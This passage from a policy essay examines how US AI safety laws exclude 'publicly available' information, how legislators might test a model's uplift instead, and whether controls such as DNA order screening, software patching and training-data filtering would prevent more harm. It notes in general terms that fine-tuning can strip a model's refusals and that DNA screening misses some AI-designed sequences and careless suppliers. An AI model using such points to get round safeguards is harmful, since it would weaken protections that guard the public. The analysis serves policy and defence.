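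Taken literally, the bill might even exempt a model because it has been released, since the help a model gives is publicly available once anyone can download it. Legislators almost certainly didn't intend this, and Rep. Trahan's office describes the requirement as assistance "not otherwise publicly available". Adding "otherwise" to the bill would solve that problem. To stop developers from relying on each other's models, Congress would also have to specify that assistance from another foundation model doesn't count as publicly available.

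Whether a model's answer counts as publicly available once someone posts it on a website depends on what "source" means. The website is literally a source other than a foundation model, but the text came from one. Excluding foundation models as sources would achieve little if anyone could turn a dangerous answer into public information by pasting it into a forum, so a court might consider where the text originated.

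That reading would prevent such conversion but would be hard to apply, since publishers often don't disclose whether a model wrote a web page. Legislators could instead count only sources published before a fixed date, although this would exclude new research by people. They would also have to decide what happens if an answer becomes public after a developer has assessed its model. The simplest rule would be to judge the assessment by what was public at the time, and require the developer to account for later changes when it next updates the assessment.

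### What a model does

The exclusion applies only to information that a model gives people. A separate part of each American definition covers what a model does without meaningful human oversight. If an agent breaks into a power company's network by exploiting a flaw that researchers have already described, the danger comes from the attack, even though the information about the flaw is public. The agent's commands would be harmless on a web page and cause damage only when a computer runs them. For this reason, it seems a weak argument that an agent acts by producing text and that similar commands are already online, as a developer might object.

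However, the state laws seem not to cover a cyberattack in which a person asks a model to turn a public description of a flaw into a working attack, then checks the result and launches it. Their definition includes expert-level help only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it includes cyberattacks only when they lack meaningful human oversight. Whether the description of the flaw was public would make no difference.

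California created this gap in September 2025, when it removed the words about assisting in a cyberattack. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. The EU Code covers help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including automated discovery of flaws. The House of Representatives bill would partly close the gap by adding cyber weapons, but its definitions don't include that term, so a program that exploits one flaw might or might not count.

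### Who decides that information was public?

The developer usually decides first whether information is already public. Under California's law, a large developer sets its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, assesses its models and publishes a summary. If its staff believe that an answer is already public, they may leave the danger out of the assessment. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Because the exclusion for public information is ambiguous, many interpretations that favor the developer could be reasonable.

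The exclusion can also affect what the authorities learn after a disaster. Developers must report harm that results from a catastrophic risk. If an attacker killed 60 people using public instructions that a model had repeated, the developer could argue that it had no duty to report the model's role because the risk didn't meet the definition of catastrophic risk. An employee who warned the authorities about the danger might also lose some protection, because part of California's whistleblower law depends on the same definition.

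A state would have to go to court to fine the developer, and none of the state laws specifies who must prove that information was public. In civil cases, the side that brings a claim normally has to prove it, but a defendant that relies on an exception often has to prove that the exception applies. Here the exception is part of the definition, so it isn't clear which rule a judge would use. New York's law also allows a large developer to argue that some other person or factor was responsible for the harm, which could give it a further defence.

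It would be sensible to make the developer prove that information was public, because it can do so with a single book or website, whereas the state would have to show that nothing similar exists anywhere. The developer also has the records of its model's outputs. A regulator might have to keep some of this evidence confidential, since a comparison of dangerous answers with their public sources would also help an attacker.

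Outside checks are weaker in California than in Illinois. Developers may redact published documents to protect public safety, so outsiders might never see why a developer considered some information public. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have access to the unredacted documents and could ask for the source of that information. California removed its audit requirement in the same amendments that added the exclusion.

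The exclusion would matter more in a law that restricted models. SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* has the same exclusion as SB 315 but would also forbid large developers from using or deploying a frontier model if doing so posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Under such a rule, whether a company may release a model could depend on whether two texts were judged substantially similar.

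### What a better test could ask

A developer can apply the exclusion by finding a public source, without running an expensive trial. The exclusion also reassures scientists and publishers of open-weight models that the law won't treat information in an encyclopedia as dangerous. Any replacement would probably cost more to apply and be less predictable.

But the exclusion measures similarity, although the law's purpose is to prevent harm. An early version of SB 1047 came closer to testing for uplift, because its definition of a hazardous capability covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model".

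"Significantly more difficult" is vague, so legislators would have to choose something to measure. Each option has costs.

| What the test could measure | Possible evidence | What remains vague | What is hard to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Hours needed for a task with and without the model | Which user to consider | That the time saved changes whether anyone succeeds |
| Skill replaced | Success rates of people with a stated background | What counts as an expert | A small difference between groups |
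| Error correction | The share of deliberate faults that users find with the model's help | How well users must describe the problem | That the test resembles a real failure |
| Severity of harm | Estimates of deaths and damage | Which scenarios are plausible | The chance of something that has never happened |
| Value to legitimate users | The number of people who would lose help they need | How to weigh everyday benefits against a rare disaster | How people use a model they have downloaded |

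A test based on time saved is easy to understand, but it must specify whose time it measures. In the earlier example of three people learning a difficult procedure, a law based only on hours saved would give more weight to the impulsive novice, who would save 1,600 hours and still fail, than to the capable amateur, who would save 240 and succeed.

Skill is closer to what legislators care about, and the state laws already refer to it with the term "expert-level", but the term is ambiguous. A regulator could argue that a model gives expert-level assistance by citing the written test on which a model beat most virologists. A developer could respond with the laboratory trial, in which novices with models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without them.

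A legislature could settle this by specifying the comparison. For example, it could apply the 20-point threshold suggested earlier to people with a science degree doing harmless but similar tasks, comparing those who have a foundation model with those who have the same equipment but no model. By the formula in the section on experiments, a trial would need about 65 people in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 30%. If the threshold were halved, detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 215 people in each group, more than three times as many.

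Error correction could be cheaper to test. Researchers could give novices failed procedures with known faults and record how many they fix with and without a model. This would measure help that the current exclusion for publicly available information can easily miss, since every suggestion the model makes might already be in a manual. But the novices would have to describe the problem themselves, as they would in a real laboratory.

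How much uplift the law should tolerate would depend on the severity of the possible harm and the value of the help to legitimate users. A model that doubles a beginner's chance of picking a lock is less worrying than one that doubles the chance of making a contagious virus. The state laws account for severity through their thresholds for deaths and damage, but not for the value of the help. The FRONTIER Act would have outside verifiers compare the benefits and risks of a whole model. That comparison is too broad for deciding whether to filter one kind of answer, because a model can be valuable in medicine without helping anonymous users with every dangerous procedure. RAND's 2004 test for maps, by contrast, included the downsides of restricting each piece of information.

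A combined test could have two stages. First, a developer could exclude an answer by showing that a person with the same background could get equally usable help from a source other than a foundation model, without much more time or skill. This would quickly exclude the textbook passage, but usually not a tailored combination of forty papers or a long series of troubleshooting replies. The developer would then have to estimate the uplift from the remaining answers, using trials where practical and expert judgement elsewhere.

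The amount of proof needed could depend on what the law requires. If a developer only has to assess and report a risk, including too much takes some staff time and adds a few pages. Expert judgement would then be enough, and the legislature might not need an exclusion, since the state laws already require a material contribution to a disaster and, for weapons, expert-level assistance. If the law can stop a release, a mistake could deprive millions of people of a useful model, so officials should need stronger evidence of uplift, such as a trial.

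Officials would often have to decide without such evidence, because a good trial can take longer than the time between model releases. A legislature could let them impose temporary safeguards on a hosted model while researchers finish the trial. For an open-weight model, officials would have to decide whether to delay publication, and a delay would be easier to reverse than a release.

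## Would controls elsewhere in the chain prevent more harm?

One argument is that if information can't be contained, the law should control the steps an attacker must still take after reading it. A legislature could then stop trying to decide which AI answers are too helpful. 1a3orn gives the example of guarding uranium and leaving physics textbooks alone. Wang and colleagues make a more cautious argument, recommending that regulators look at the whole risk chain rather than AI alone and strengthen whatever limits harm along it.

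The argument is especially strong for specialised biological tools, such as programs that design proteins. Halstead explained that the leading ones are fairly cheap to develop, come from research groups in many countries and are mostly free to download, so a rule for their developers would be hard to enforce. The amount of computation used in training is also a less reliable guide to danger for these tools than for chatbots. The since-rescinded American executive order set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but at most three known models exceeded it when Halstead wrote. The tools are also hard to test, because finding out whether one can design a dangerous virus might require making the virus.

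### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories often buy DNA instead of extracting it from living things. They send a supplier a genetic sequence, and the supplier makes the molecule and posts it. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 made it clear that people could misuse this technology. Private companies took the first steps to prevent misuse, and were voluntarily using screening software by the mid-2000s.

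A DNA supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Gammack, drawing on experience at a DNA company, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the supplier finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Checking customers doesn't replace checking sequences, according to *Beyond sequence similarity*, partly because screening is also meant to prevent accidents. A respectable university could order something hazardous by mistake. Sequence checks also flag some harmless orders, which a second look at the customer can help to clear.

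Screening doesn't depend on keeping any science secret. Somebody still has to turn a published sequence into a molecule, and the supplier can screen the order the same way whether the buyer learned what to order from a library, a hosted chatbot or an open-weight model.

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports. AI companies have an interest in a rule whose costs fall on another industry, but leaders of DNA companies signed too, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, one of the letter's organisers. Gammack explains that DNA companies might want regulation because screening costs money and delays some orders, and a supplier that skips it may win the customers that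 a careful one turns away.

### The law on screening at the end of 2026

The United States requires screening only for federally funded research. ASPR's web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the first version of this policy, which the White House published in April 2024. An executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027.

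Under a new US policy, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists the requirements for certification: suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. With limited exceptions for offline use, these machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

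Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does no screening, and a later administration could rewrite the policy without Congress's approval. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would go further. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the Senate bill, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would have the commerce secretary require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. Neither bill had passed by mid-November, and both will lapse when the new Congress begins in January. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants their sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the new session.

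Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a Biotech Act, which can bind suppliers only after the European Parliament and the member states agree to it. In the meantime, American policy may affect suppliers abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market, even without a treaty.

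### What screening misses

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used freely available AI design programs to produce altered versions of proteins of concern, and found that existing screening software didn't detect them reliably (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Science, October 2025). They then developed and deployed updates that greatly improved detection, particularly of the versions most likely to work like the originals.

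The study took place on computers. As Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out, it didn't show that the altered proteins would be dangerous, and screening companies had released their fixes before the paper appeared. The gap is smaller now, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* reports that the updated tools still varied in performance in later tests.

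*Compounding asymmetries* also describes a more basic failure, in which 36 of 38 suppliers tested filled worrying orders from a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. They included 12 of the 13 tested suppliers that belonged to the industry's own screening consortium. Better software helps little if a supplier doesn't act on what it finds, so NIST's plan to test suppliers as well as their software may be one of the most useful parts of the new American policy. However, the policy makes NIST's duties depend on funding, and it isn't clear that NIST will have the money.

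Screening would have gaps even if Sentinel Bio, the non-profit that helped to fund the laboratory trial of novices, met its targets for 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes these targets. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, such an order sent to a random supplier would be recognised 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). Screening can work when the biology is public, but it works better if attackers don't know which suppliers are careless, and Monrad and colleagues also want to stop them from finding out.

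*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University sees further limits in the American policy. The policy applies only in the United States, leaves out machines that laboratories already own, and doesn't cover ways of altering DNA that don't start with synthesis. She supports screening but calls it one tool among many, and would spend more on vaccines and preparing hospitals. In the earlier formula, screening lowers *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds, and vaccines lower *H*, the damage if it does.

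### Fixing software before attackers find the flaws

A cyberattack doesn't need a delivery from a supplier, so the nearest equivalent to screening is to remove the flaw that the attack would use. A researcher finds the flaw and tells the software's maker privately, the maker writes a fix, and users install it. The last step is often the slowest. Microsoft published a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt British hospitals and many other organisations that hadn't installed the fix.

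AI developers can help by giving defenders a new model before anyone else, as OpenAI has done with staged access to its cyber models. Its researchers' discovery of 81 serious flaws in Firefox shows how much a defender may find with such a model. The value of early access depends on how long it lasts. In an invented example, defenders take 10 days to find a flaw and 30 days to fix it, after which half of the remaining vulnerable computers install the fix every 30 days. If attackers get an equally good model after 90 days, 50 days of updating have passed, and the share of computers still vulnerable is

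0.5^(50/30) ≈ 0.31

With a lead of 180 days, it would be about 4%. The voluntary 30-day period in the June 2026 executive order would end before the fix existed, but a government that learned of the danger could at least warn people.

Some computers never get fixed, because their manufacturer has closed or nobody remembers that they are connected to the internet. Defence also creates public information, because a published fix reveals where the flaw was. GPT-6 Astra could turn published flaws into working attacks, and as models make this faster, users have less time to install each fix. Unlike DNA screening, early access therefore depends on keeping each flaw secret at least until its fix is ready.

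### Removing knowledge from the training data

Developers can also apply controls before a model exists, by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. If a model is only trained to refuse, the dangerous knowledge stays in its parameters and fine-tuning can often recover it, which isn't possible if the model never learned the material.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch on data that had been filtered in several stages to remove text related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small compared with frontier models. The models lacked much of the knowledge that researchers use as a stand-in for dangerous biology, but showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

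The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models whose safeguards had been added after training, which is a large improvement for an open-weight model.

Filtering training data doesn't give permanent protection, because someone with enough text, skill and computing power can teach a model whatever its developer left out. The finding about unrelated abilities also doesn't cover the people filtering is most likely to affect, such as vaccine researchers, who may need the papers that a filter removes. A developer that filters too much has to train the model further or start again, whereas it could correct an overly strict classifier by changing a setting.

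The study also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied along with the question, for example through a search tool. This is a serious limitation when the information is public, because a model that can search the web may find the filtered-out papers in seconds. Filtering should therefore work best for material that is hard to find, or against people who run a model without a search tool and don't know what information to give it.

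A regulator could verify that the chatbot's training data contained none of the three papers behind the worrying answer, but the laboratory assistant could still combine them because the laboratory company had put them in its library. A rule about knowledge in the model covers only the parameters. To regulate the help a user gets, the law also has to cover the library, the search tool and the filters around them. The laboratory company can exclude a few papers from its own library and watch for suspicious searches. Nobody can apply these controls when a person connects a downloaded model to a search engine at home.

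### Comparing the controls

| Control | Attackers it can stop | Who bears the cost | Does it work for open-weight models? | Does it need the information to be secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | People who rely on what the model knows and can't supply the missing sources | Developers, and researchers in the filtered subjects | Yes, until someone retrains the model heavily | Largely, since a model can read public sources |
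| Training the model to refuse | People who can't get around the refusals | Developers, and users with legitimate questions | Poorly, because fine-tuning can remove refusals | No |
| Checking and monitoring who uses the model | People who need a hosted model and can't pass as legitimate users | Hosts, and users without an institution to vouch for them | No | No |
| Screening physical inputs such as DNA | People who have to buy the input from a supplier that checks | Suppliers, and laboratories whose orders take longer | Yes | No, though the weak points of screening should stay secret |
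| Finding and fixing software flaws | People who rely on flaws that defenders have fixed | Software makers, volunteers, and everyone who installs updates | Yes | Until the fix is ready |
| Punishing criminal acts | People whom the penalty deters, or whom the police catch while they prepare | Police, courts and taxpayers | Yes | No |

Most controls that work for open-weight models don't involve the model. Among the controls on AI itself, only filtering the training data keeps some of its effect after someone downloads the model, but publicly available information undermines filtering more than it does the others.

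### Can later controls replace rules on models?

There are several good arguments that controls elsewhere in the chain, such as screening DNA orders, would prevent more harm than regulating AI. Screening covers attackers who use a stolen model, a foreign model or no AI. It doesn't require regulators to measure how much a model helps an attacker or decide which information was already public, and it doesn't restrict what students can ask a chatbot. Far fewer people order synthetic DNA than use chatbots, so there are fewer false alarms and staff can investigate them. A government with limited money and political support might reasonably start with screening.

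Whether it should also regulate models depends largely on how many attacks the later controls stop. Let *d* be the share they stop, and *m* the share of the risk that a rule on models would remove if there were no later controls. If the two work independently, the rule on models removes a further

*m* × (1 − *d*)

of the original risk. Take a rule that would halve the risk on its own, so that *m* is 0.5. If later controls stop 72% of attacks, it removes another 14% of the original risk. If they stop 99%, it removes only 0.5%, and the burden on developers and users might not be worth it. The test in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled the orders suggests that screening has been nowhere near 99%.

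But controls are rarely independent, because a skilled attacker is more likely to get past all of them. Imagine 90 unskilled attackers and 10 skilled ones who face two later controls, each of which stops 80% of the unskilled and 10% of the skilled. About 12 of the 100 get past both:

90 × 0.2² + 10 × 0.9² = 11.7

Most of those 12 are skilled. Now suppose a model makes ten of the unskilled attackers as capable as the skilled ones. The number who get through rises to

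80 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.9² = 19.4

That is an increase of two-thirds, though neither control has changed. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real weakness in the claim that later controls make rules on models unnecessary. Many later controls work because most attackers make mistakes, and a model that corrects those mistakes makes them less effective.

Screening can also depend on controls on design tools. Halstead warned in his post that these tools might one day produce agents that resemble no known pathogen, which a database of known sequences wouldn't catch. Screening would then have to improve along with the tools. A rule on the tools' release could give the people who design screening time to catch up, as early access does for software makers.

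People who favour several layers of controls still have to justify each one, since they could otherwise use "defence in depth" to excuse any number of weak and burdensome rules. A layer is worth adding if it stops attackers the others miss without burdening everyone else too much. DNA screening passes this test easily because it covers people whom no rule on models can reach. Refusals on a hosted model pass it less easily if an equally capable open-weight model is available.

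### Harms with no physical step

Some harms involve nothing physical to screen. Cyberattacks, automated fraud, sexual images made without consent and propaganda campaigns can all go from a model to their victims over a network. Attackers may need computers and accounts, but everyone else online needs them too, so checks on those would be much less selective than checks on orders for dangerous DNA.

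Most of these harms have a later step that somebody can control. A bank can delay an unusual transfer, a website can take down an image, and a software maker can fix a flaw. These controls work best when the harm is gradual or reversible, and less well against an attack that does its damage within minutes. That is why access to the most capable cyber models matters more than access to a model that only explains biology.

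Propaganda is even harder to control this way, because the last step in a persuasion campaign is a person reading something and changing their mind. A government can't control that step without deciding what people may read. It could require platforms to remove networks of fake accounts, but it would have to let people use a model to write persuasive articles and publish them under their own names.
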